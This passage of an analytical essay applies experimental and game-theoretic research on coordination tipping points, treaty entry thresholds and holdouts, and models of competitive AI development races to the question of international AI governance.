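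Weber also offers no way to rescue a large group that has already failed to coordinate. Brandts and Cooper (2006) tested one by raising the rewards for coordinating after groups had settled into a bad outcome. Coordination improved, a small increase worked as well as a large one, and most of the improvement survived when the rewards fell again. A temporary incentive might therefore have a lasting effect, at least where nobody is tempted to free ride. Letting players choose whom they play with may also help. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), groups could merge, members could leave, and larger groups could earn more. Small "seed" groups set a standard of high effort, and large, efficient groups came to prevail in most communities.

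Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment adds an incentive to free ride and lets players choose whether to remove it. Students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of five. Four times, each group chose a game by public majority vote and then played it for five rounds. Twenty groups chose between the prisoner's dilemma and the cheap tipping game, and another twenty chose between the prisoner's dilemma and the costly tipping game.

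The cheap game gives up nothing, since universal contribution pays 10 just as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Eleven groups chose it at once, and the other nine switched at the second vote. In the costly game the best outcome pays only 8. All twenty groups began with the prisoner's dilemma instead, and ten never left it, although contributions in that game fell from 62 per cent in the first round to 5 per cent in the last. The groups that did switch ended up with everyone contributing. Groups that had cooperated moderately well in the prisoner's dilemma were the slowest to leave it, and probably lost money as a result. (Barrett and Dannenberg concede that the groups that stayed might have done badly in the other game as well.)

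The vote itself seems to have helped. A majority of three exceeds the costly game's tipping point of 2.5, so when three players publicly voted for that game, the other two could infer that contributing would now earn them more. In a third treatment, another twenty groups had to play both games before their first vote. Five failed to coordinate in the costly game and never chose it afterwards. A public commitment by enough members can prevent a failure that would otherwise discourage a group from trying again.

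Everyone in those experiments was free to change course. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested what a minority can do if it refuses to change. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30 members. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each player typed a name for it. Players earned 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates all switched to another and kept using it whatever the others did.

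In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the population, an average of only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where confederates made up a quarter or more, most of the others adopted it. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 per cent. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

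A model in which people use whichever name they met most often in their last twelve or so encounters predicts about 80 per cent of the players' choices. It may also explain why a few percentage points can matter so much. The chance of meeting the new name at least seven times in twelve nearly triples, from about 0.5 to 1.4 per cent, when the share of partners using it rises from 21 to 25 per cent. People who switch then add to the minority for a while, which makes the next switch more likely.

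Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent figure is not universal. In the simulations in their *Supplementary Materials* (2018), the critical share is about 40 per cent if people remember their last hundred encounters, and below 10 per cent if they like the new convention twice as much as the old one. The experiment doesn't show that a quarter of the world's states could tip the others into an AI treaty. Its participants were choosing names for a face, and one name was as good as another, so they gave nothing up by switching. The confederates who promoted the new name were following a script, whereas states in their position would bear the burden of restraint for as long as the others held out.

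Outside the laboratory, researchers disagree even about Schelling's best-known case, in which white residents leave a neighborhood once the non-white share passes some level. Heal and Kunreuther cite a study by Card, Mas and Rothstein that found strong evidence of such tipping in American cities between 1970 and 2000. In VoxEU's *The Tipping Point*, the economist William Easterly concluded from his own test that tipping did not explain why neighborhoods were still segregated in 2000.

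### Would rivals in an AI race tip?

Experiments with students and online volunteers playing for small sums don't show how much a government would risk on a rival's promise. Experiments modelled on AI races have more realistic incentives, but not more realistic stakes. The number of actors also matters. In a group of 25 equal people, one person's change of mind moves 4 per cent of the total, while in the five-actor example A's moves 40 per cent. With so few actors, the outcome may depend on one leader's judgement, so averages over many groups are of limited use.

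A more basic problem is that racing may become more attractive as others hold back. In a simple example, five developers each choose whether to race. Each one that races takes on extra danger equivalent to losing 10, and all racers are equally likely to win. In the first row of the table, the winner gets a prize of 100. In the second, winning is worth nothing in itself, but a developer loses 100 if a rival wins.

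| Other developers holding back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from racing for a prize | 10 | 15 | 23 | 40 | 90 |
| Gain from racing out of fear | 10 | 15 | 23 | 40 | −10 |

When developers race for a prize, each one that stops improves the odds for those who continue. A developer's gain from racing rises from 10 to 90 as the others stop, so there is no tipping point. When developers race out of fear, the gain rises in the same way until the last rival stops. Then the reason for racing disappears, so universal restraint is an equilibrium, but with five developers, four must stop to tip the fifth. Heal and Kunreuther call a set of everyone but one "trivial". In a race driven by fear between only two powers, either might well tip the other by stopping, but if two of five stopped, the remaining three would only have more to gain from racing.

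The table treats the danger as fixed, although it may change as others stop. Suppose each racer has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer that stops lowers the total risk by 8 percentage points if four others are still racing, but by 20 points if nobody else is, so its restraint achieves more when others also hold back. Heal and Kunreuther give a similar example from computer security, where the value of protecting one's own machine depends on whether others can still infect it. This effect favours tipping, but not by enough in a race for a prize. As the other four drop out, the safety gain from stopping grows two and a half times, while the chance of winning by staying in the race grows fivefold.

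### Can standards and market access create a tipping point?

Governments could begin with an agreement whose benefits they can withhold from outsiders, as in Barrett and Dannenberg's tipping games, rather than with restraint.

Market access is one such benefit. Suppose the five weights above are shares of the world market, and a common safety test costs a developer 20 per cent of its worldwide revenue. If A admits only systems that have passed the test, developers will take it rather than lose 40 per cent of their revenue. B could also achieve this alone, and C could do it with D or E. Once developers have paid for the test, the other governments can require it too without losing any suppliers.

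Barrett and Dannenberg see the shipping treaty MARPOL as an example of this kind of tipping. MARPOL requires oil tankers to keep their cargo separate from their ballast water, and ports can turn away ships that don't comply. A tanker that few ports will admit is a poor investment, so owners and ports both have reason to adopt the standard once enough others have. Governments turned to this equipment standard only in the 1970s, after more than fifty years of trying to limit oil discharges directly, which was cheaper in theory but hard to monitor. By the time of Barrett and Dannenberg's paper, virtually all tankers complied. The two economists interpret the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members similarly.

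Shared testing can also become more attractive as more members join, because they divide its fixed costs. Suppose a joint testing body costs 60 a year, and each member gains 8 a year because the others accept its test results. With seven members, each pays about 8.6 and loses about 0.6. With eight or more, each pays at most 7.5 and gains overall. The first seven would therefore bear only a small loss until an eighth joined. They could avoid that loss with an entry threshold, a clause under which nobody owes anything until eight have signed.

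However, these devices only tip developers into complying with a test at the point of sale. The test covers the systems a developer sells, so a developer could pass it while training a more dangerous system for its own research. Governments could extend the condition and admit only developers that also accept limits on training. Complying would then also mean giving up the chance of winning the race, which might be worth far more than 20 per cent of revenue. In the example, if compliance cost even 50 per cent, A alone could not make it worthwhile. A and B together, with 65 per cent of the market, still could, but only for developers that depend on sales abroad. A military project that sells nothing would lose no revenue by staying out.

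## What do earlier treaties show about indispensable members and holdouts?

A treaty may take effect only once a set number of states ratify it (formally accept it, usually after a vote at home), once states that account for a set share of some activity do so, or once every state on a list does. The International Criminal Court needed 60 ratifications. The 1946 whaling convention needed six, including those of Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union and the United States. According to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), almost all international environmental treaties require a minimum number of members, but researchers knew little about how well this promotes cooperation.

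### How an entry threshold changes the game

In Barrett's linear model with ten states, each state that restrains itself loses 10 units of payoff and gives every state, including itself, 4. A stable agreement has three members. Suppose instead that the treaty takes effect only once a threshold number of states have joined, and that no state restrains itself before then. The table shows one state's payoff with thresholds of ten and seven.

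| Other states that sign | 5 or fewer | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of ten: sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Threshold of ten: stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold of seven: sign | 0 | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 |
| Threshold of seven: stay out | 0 | 0 | 28 | 32 | 36 |

With a threshold of ten, free riding is impossible. If the other nine have signed, the last state chooses between 30 and nothing. If they haven't, its signature costs it nothing, because the treaty doesn't take effect. This is a very mild assurance game. States A and B each had to be two thirds sure of the other before restraint paid, whereas here any chance that the others will sign is enough. (If nobody signs, that is an equilibrium too, since one signature changes nothing.)

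With a threshold of seven, three states can still free ride. The seventh state signs because it gets 18 by signing and nothing otherwise. An eighth would get 22 by signing but 28 by staying out. Every state would prefer to be one of the three outsiders, but the clause still raises membership from three to seven and each member's payoff from 2 to 18.

States that don't intend to sign a treaty may still accept a minimum participation rule. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) models the choice in three stages: countries agree on the minimum, then each decides whether to sign, and then they settle how much to do. In equilibrium, they choose a minimum that constrains them, and a coalition forms that leaves some countries out. In the linear example, future outsiders might accept the rule because an outsider gets 28 when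 seven states restrain themselves but only 12 when three do. They might still stop short of requiring everyone to sign, because a state confident of being the only outsider would prefer a threshold of nine, which gives it 36, to a threshold of ten, which gives it 30.

All this depends on states believing that the treaty will lapse if too few sign. If nine of ten states have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine get nothing under the clause, but they could get 26 each by going ahead without the tenth. If the tenth expects them to do that, it will refuse and collect 36. The clause therefore has to be hard to change.

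The clause also does little to keep members in. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty doesn't end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. A state that leaves the ten-member treaty gets 36 instead of 30 if the other nine carry on. To deter withdrawal, the members would need a second clause ending everyone's obligations if membership falls too low.

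A state whose signature is needed to meet the threshold can also demand something in return for signing. Once nine of the ten necessary states have signed, the last is holding up gains of 30 for each of the others, or 270 in all. It could demand much of that, even though it would itself gain 30 by signing. If several states try this, each will wait to be the last, and the treaty may never take effect.

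If a treaty takes effect only once every state on a named list has joined, any of those states can block it. If it instead requires members that together account for a certain share of some activity, a state's power to block it depends on which others are willing to join. For example, if the willing states account for 70 per cent of the activity and the threshold is 55 per cent, one of them can block the treaty by refusing to join only if it accounts for more than 15 per cent.

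### Montreal: a threshold backed by a trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. *Article 16* of the treaty, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), set a start date of 1 January 1989, provided that at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified by then. Together they had to account for at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. Eleven is a small number, so the consumption requirement mattered more. A single state could have blocked the treaty only if it consumed more than a third of the world total.

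The treaty took effect on the planned date, and a treaty-series note on the Omani legal site Qanoon confirms that ratifications had met both conditions. No last holdout therefore had the chance to demand concessions in return for ratifying. It also means that we can't tell whether any state ratified because of the threshold, since the same states might have done so without it.

The threshold gave the remaining third of the market no reason to join, so the negotiators restricted trade with non-members. Under the treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members also initially had to hold their consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, at the 1986 level. From 1993, they could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so those sales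 used up the seller's own allowance.

The threshold made the trade ban more powerful. Because members represented at least two thirds of consumption from the first day, a producer outside the treaty stood to lose most of the world market at once, and more with each new member. The same ban among a few small consumers might not have persuaded anyone to join. In Barrett and Dannenberg's terms, the threshold ensured that the agreement didn't begin below its tipping point.

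### Kyoto: how Russia became necessary

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. It could enter into force only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialised states that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 (UN Treaty Collection, *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*).

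The Sun Journal (2004) put the American share of those emissions at 36 per cent and the Russian share at 17. At first, neither country's ratification was necessary on its own. If all the others ratified, the total would be 83 per cent without Russia and 64 per cent without the United States. The total would fall short, at 47 per cent, only if both stayed out.

After President George W. Bush withdrew American support for the Kyoto treaty in 2001, Russian ratification became vital, as UN News' *UN's Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force* (2005) explains. The American refusal made Russia necessary without any change in Russia itself, whose 1990 emissions were fixed.

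The European Union and Japan were necessary too. With the United States out, the others could spare just 9 points, and the European Union, as a bloc, had about a quarter of the total. When Australia also refused, the margin shrank to about 7 points, which made Japan necessary, with about 8.5 per cent. But the Europeans and Japanese had ratified in 2002, so of the three, only Russia could still offer its ratification in exchange for something. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin said that this would help Russia's ratification of Kyoto. Russia ratified that November, and the treaty took effect on 16 February 2005.

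The Kyoto Protocol's entry into force changed less than its number of parties might suggest. *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 05*, a United Nations announcement carried by New Zealand's Scoop, counted 128 parties, of which only thirty industrialised countries took on binding emissions limits. Brazil, China, India and Indonesia were among the parties without limits. Such states could therefore supply most of the 55 ratifications the treaty needed. Canada, which did have a target, later withdrew.

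The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States, which left the largest industrialised emitter without a limit on its emissions. An AI treaty with a similar entry-into-force clause could also take effect without constraining a leading developer.

### The test ban: 44 vetoes and very few tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never taken effect, yet governments have almost stopped testing nuclear weapons. To take effect, it must be ratified by 44 named states, all with nuclear weapons or the potential to build them, according to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

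The test ban treaty can't enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have done neither. Russia ratified, but revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026, but this didn't bring entry into force any closer because Tonga isn't one of the 44.

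A requirement that every named state ratify is likely to fail even if almost all of them are willing. If each of the 44 states had an independent 95 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would is only about 10 per cent. Real decisions aren't independent. The American refusal to ratify, for example, gave Russia a reason to withdraw its own ratification. Each named state also has a veto even if it didn't want the treaty, so the others may have nothing to offer that would change its mind.

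Even so, fewer than 12 of the more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 took place in the past three decades. The rate fell from about forty tests a year before the treaty to about one every three years since.

The treaty may deserve only part of the credit. The United States last tested in 1992, four years before the treaty existed, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) notes that the largest nuclear powers have kept voluntary moratoria since the 1990s. But the treaty's supporters set up its monitoring network without waiting for it to take effect. More than 90 per cent of the 337 planned sites are running, under a preparatory commission in Vienna. They make it harder to test unnoticed, whether or not the treaty is in force.

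The nuclear powers' restraint on testing looks like conditional cooperation. Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026) reports that Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in November 2026 that Moscow was keeping to its moratorium but would respond in kind if the United States or anyone else tested. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that he meant to resume testing to be on an equal footing with Russia and China. The specialists quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected that if he did, other countries would follow and use the opportunity to catch up on nuclear knowledge. If they are right, the United States benefits from a moratorium that it could end on its own.

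So one power could probably set off a round of testing, but no single power can bring the treaty into force, because nine states still have to ratify it. An actor that can break up cooperation may not be equally able to create it.

Suspicion could end the moratorium too. Trump has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to learn to recognise "decoupled" tests, which China is allegedly carrying out. In such a test, the bomb explodes in a large cavity, which muffles the shock to the surrounding rock. A state that refrains from testing only while others do must be able to detect these muffled tests.

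### Landmines: a ban without the largest military powers

The Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, gave no state a veto because ratification by any 40 states was enough for it to take effect. It gained 122 signatories on 3 and 4 December 1997, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), and took effect in 1999. China, India, Russia and the United States are among the 35 states now outside the treaty, according to an AFP report published by Boursorama, *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

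The mine ban treaty could work without holdouts such as China because much of its benefit is local. A government that clears its minefields and destroys its stocks makes its own people safer, even if China keeps its mines. But a government that fears invasion may also see mines as a defence, and then the likely invader's actions matter a great deal.

Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia. They were the first states to withdraw, and all five border Russia or its exclave of Kaliningrad. Russia never joined the treaty, so its absence alone can't explain the timing of their withdrawal. Its invasion of Ukraine, where it has used mines extensively, made that absence more dangerous for its neighbours.

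A fellow member can also stop complying without leaving. In July 2025, Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty while it fought Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) argues that the treaty doesn't allow this, and reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new mines. (Human Rights Watch helped found the campaign for the ban.)

The withdrawals hadn't set off a general exodus by November 2026. Five of 164 members had left, a loss of 3 per cent, but Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga had recently joined, and the treaty still had 162 members. Membership figures understate the effect on behaviour, though, because an accession like Tonga's doesn't make up for the mines that Poland and Finland plan to add. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines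 from domestic manufacturers and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028.

Russia was therefore not necessary for the treaty as a whole, but its conduct was decisive for the members it threatened. A group of states could likewise start an AI agreement without a major military power, but later lose the members that most fear that power.

### The INF Treaty: when two parties were enough

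The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union. They agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Both countries had to take part, and together they could remove their missiles from Europe regardless of what other countries did.

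The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had only two parties, so there was no free riding by other members and no membership threshold to negotiate. Each country could inspect the other's missile sites until 2001. From 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in August 2019. Under the treaty, each party could punish a violation only by ceasing to comply itself, which ended the agreement.

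American officials also complained that China was free to build missiles that the treaty banned for the United States. This mattered little in 1987, when the treaty was signed, but by 2019 China had a large arsenal of them. Even if both parties had kept their promises, they could no longer limit such missiles among the major powers without China.

### What happens when a large member leaves?

Simulations let researchers compare a treaty with and without a member's withdrawal, whereas observers of a real withdrawal see only what happened. In *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (2020), Sælen, Hovi and colleagues simulated the 2015 agreement, under which countries set their own climate pledges and renew them every five years. The model has 162 actors, counting the European Union as one.

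Each country starts from the effort implied by its first pledge and adds a response to the others. In simplified form,

pledge = own starting effort + r × what others seem to be contributing.

The last term averages what the other countries have delivered and what they have promised, with the promises discounted for doubts about their credibility. Larger emitters count for more. The number r measures reciprocity. If r is 0.5, a country raises its own pledge by half a percentage point when the others seem to contribute one point more.

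One large defector does more damage when r is higher, meaning that countries reward one another's efforts more readily. Suppose that everyone trusts everyone's promises, and that a country with 15 per cent of emissions cuts one point less than it would have. If r is 0.5, the other countries eventually cut about 0.13 points less each. If r is 0.9, they cut about 0.57 points less each, and the worldwide loss is more than four times what the first country's own emissions account for. The loss grows this much because the other countries respond to one another as well as to the country that held back.

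Sælen and colleagues compared three scenarios. In one, the United States never leaves. In the other two, President Trump serves one or two terms, American emissions cuts start four or ten years late, and his successor immediately returns to the earlier level of ambition. The researchers ran more than a million combinations of assumptions about reciprocity, compliance and trust, and counted how many kept total emissions within a generous estimate of what would limit warming to 2°C.

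| Share of combinations within the 2°C budget | No withdrawal | Four-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries never weaken their pledges | 0.64% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Countries may weaken their pledges | 0.47% | 0.23% | 0.08% |

Even a temporary American withdrawal cuts the number of successful combinations by about half, and a ten-year delay cuts it by more than four fifths. In one optimistic setting, the withdrawal first reduces American efforts, but from about 2040 it affects other countries' emissions more than American ones. Without reciprocity, other countries don't react and the total effect is small.

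These percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions tested, not probabilities. Sælen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how likely each combination is, and a different grid of assumptions would give different shares. They also allow only zero or positive values of r, which makes the situation an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, r would be negative, and other countries would partly make up for an American withdrawal by doing more. The model therefore could not have produced a result in which the withdrawal led other countries to do more. It shows how large and how delayed the damage could be if countries reciprocate, but it doesn't test whether they do.

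The United States returned to the Paris Agreement in 2021, but Trump withdrew it again at the start of his second term. Van Coppenolle argues that this second withdrawal may make the agreement more robust. Sælen and colleagues cite a 2017 argument by Kemp that a reluctant United States might do less harm outside the agreement than inside it. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that the United States would behave like other members if it stayed.

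A large country's role may matter more than its formal membership. In *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump*, Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues (2017) modelled small groups of countries that cooperate on climate outside the Paris institutions. In the model, the lack of American leadership held these clubs back considerably, but whether the United States was a potential follower or a laggard made less difference.

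### How far do these cases carry over to AI?

A handful of treaties can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. These treaties are also well known because they clearly succeeded or failed. If a holdout's refusal discourages governments from negotiating at all, there is no treaty to study, so a list of treaties probably understates how often one state prevents an agreement.

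Negotiators choose thresholds deliberately, and they may require two thirds of consumption because they already know that states accounting for that share are willing to join. The treaty would then take effect on time, as the Montreal Protocol did, but not because of the threshold.

A wave of ratifications can occur without tipping, in which early members bring in later ones. *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, which studies the timing of Montreal Protocol ratifications, allows for the benefit of membership to grow over time. That growth alone could lead governments to join one after another. To show tipping, a researcher has to separate the influence of early members from this trend.

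The treaties also differ in how easily members could detect cheating and replace what they gave up. Companies developed substitutes for CFCs, and customs officers could inspect shipments. The INF Treaty left missiles launched from ships and aircraft legal, so each side kept other ways to reach the same targets. Seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion, and the United States can use simulations to learn a good deal about its weapons without testing them. Landmines are cheap and easy to hide, and Russia's neighbours evidently concluded they had no adequate replacement.

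A ban on the largest AI training runs could be harder to verify than any of these treaties, and harder for developers to accept. Unlike an underground nuclear test, training produces no seismic signal, and a developer that believes the next system will bring a lasting lead has no substitute for it. An agreement to report serious incidents would require much less, and its members could start without waiting for the most reluctant power, as most states did with the landmine ban.

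## If the leading AI developer holds back, will its rivals follow?

A leading developer could slow down before any treaty exists, hoping that its rivals would do the same. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). In the two-state assurance game, each side moves once, and if one side visibly holds back, the other will too. But a rival in a race takes time to respond, and it can use that time to catch up.

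### A race that nobody can stop

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

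If the winning team's AI works, that team gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. If the AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. When e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The runner-up would then get about s − Δ, instead of the s(1 − e) it gets if the leader wins, so overtaking is worthwhile only if es is larger than Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the maximum is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, the maximum rises to 0.6. In this model, a leader can use its lead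 to be safer, but its caution doesn't make anyone else more careful.

The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with full enmity and μ = 2, which means skill can count for twice as much as cutting corners.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
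| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams add danger because a team that cuts corners makes a disaster more likely only in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more rivals, there are fewer such cases. Knowledge adds danger because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to take risks. (When enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.)

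Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams make disaster more likely. If teams know their own capability but not their rivals', only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

In this model, each team chooses its safety level once, and it can't stop or see a rival slow down. To study whether rivals would follow a developer that slows down, we need a model in which developers can change their speed and respond to one another.

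### Pacing the frontier

Fudenberg and Koh published such a model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to pace the development of frontier AI. In the model, each of two firms chooses how fast its capability grows, at a speed between 0 and 1 that it can change at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, below 1.

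There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm rises above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) can grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. A firm that races develops at speed 1, and one that paces moves along the threshold at speed g.

Until disaster strikes, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate

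exp(αA − βB),

where α is larger than β. The firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by less.

A firm that slows from 1 to g gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm recovers (1 − g)β, so joint restraint costs it only (1 − g)(α − β). Whether this is worthwhile depends on the danger the firms avoid. Fudenberg and Koh measure that danger by the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make permanent racing, starting at the safety threshold, as unattractive as the actual, changing hazard makes it.

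| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2 | Stable patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

Below the first cutoff, each firm would race even if it were sure the other would slow down. Above the second, a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. Once the rival catches up, slowing down alone achieves nothing, because the rival keeps the danger going by itself.

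Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the parameters in the table, an effective hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3. The leader is at the safety threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader races, its expected payoff is 0.3448 times its initial rate of profit. If it paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader must race too and gets 0.3396. If the rival paces from then on, the leader gets about 0.370.

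The leader can't tell whether a rival intends to cooperate until that rival has caught up. Even a rival that intends to cooperate races while it is behind, because its progress raises its profits and adds no danger. So the leader has to give up its lead before it can find out whether the rival will follow its example.

If the leader thinks that the rival will pace with probability p, slowing down is worthwhile when

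0.3396 + 0.0303p > 0.3448,

which means that p has to be above about 17 per cent. That is a modest amount of trust, but the lead is small. With a lead of 0.2, the leader gives up profits for twice as long before it gains anything, and it has to be about 48 per cent sure. With a lead of 0.3, slowing down at once doesn't pay even if the leader is certain that the rival will cooperate.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader becomes more careful as its lead grows. It stays ahead while taking precautions and still wins the race, whereas the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model has to let its rival catch up. A long lead therefore makes it easier for a developer to be careful alone, but harder for it to wait for others.

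Pacing also has to begin early enough. Systems already above the safety threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so a leader far above it would face a long wait at high risk. Beyond a certain point, the leader does better by continuing to race, even in the equilibrium where firms would have paced if they had started from a safer position.

In this model, faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the second cutoff falls from 1 to 0.8, and universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

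Fiercer rivalry (a larger β) lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged. When β is 1.8, the cutoffs are 0.1 and 1. Firms then gain more by slowing down together but have no more reason to slow down alone, so their expectations of each other matter over a wider range.

Each firm can also keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard never exceeds the second cutoff, this threat works if and only if both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. In their model, however, the firms compete until disaster strikes, so it leaves out Abraham and colleagues' point that AGI could end the game.

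### What if a rival can hide its best models?

A firm may finish a new model months before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where firms can hide their progress for a period L. A firm that secretly races during that period builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

With the same parameters and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay, L, is at most about 0.61. In that time, a racing firm's profits would grow about 3.4 times if its rival stood still. With a hazard of 0.6, the delay can be at most about 0.09. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the delay, but so is joint racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the delay. They assume that hidden models cause no harm before release, which leaves out accidents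 during training and testing.

Fudenberg and Koh's July 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, looks more closely at what firms know about each other. In their model, a firm that stops cannot restart, and the danger ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than a firm would if its rival had already stopped. The first to stop knows that its rival will see this and then have no reason to continue.

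If news that a firm has stopped travels slowly, that firm faces the same danger as before until its rival notices. With a long enough delay, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. With a short delay, the firms do stop, but each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped first. They therefore go somewhat too far, and under a technical condition the excess shrinks at least proportionally as the average delay falls.

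Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which a rational firm would like to stop immediately if its rival did. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms almost always stop. In between, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria, and faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse. A firm that will soon know may prefer to wait for confirmation, and then neither firm stops first. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

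Information raises the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because teams that learn how close their rivals are take risks. It mostly helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms learn whether a rival has slowed down and can make their own restraint depend on it. An inspector who confirmed that a laboratory had slowed down might also reveal how close it was to the leader, and the two effects would then work against each other.

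### Would a worse catastrophe deter anyone?

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, danger makes restraint easier to sustain. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race to AGI is under way, the size of the catastrophe deters nobody. In this model, two states decide whether to deploy AGI first. It costs I to deploy. With probability π the system is safe and brings the first state V, and otherwise both states lose D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

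first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

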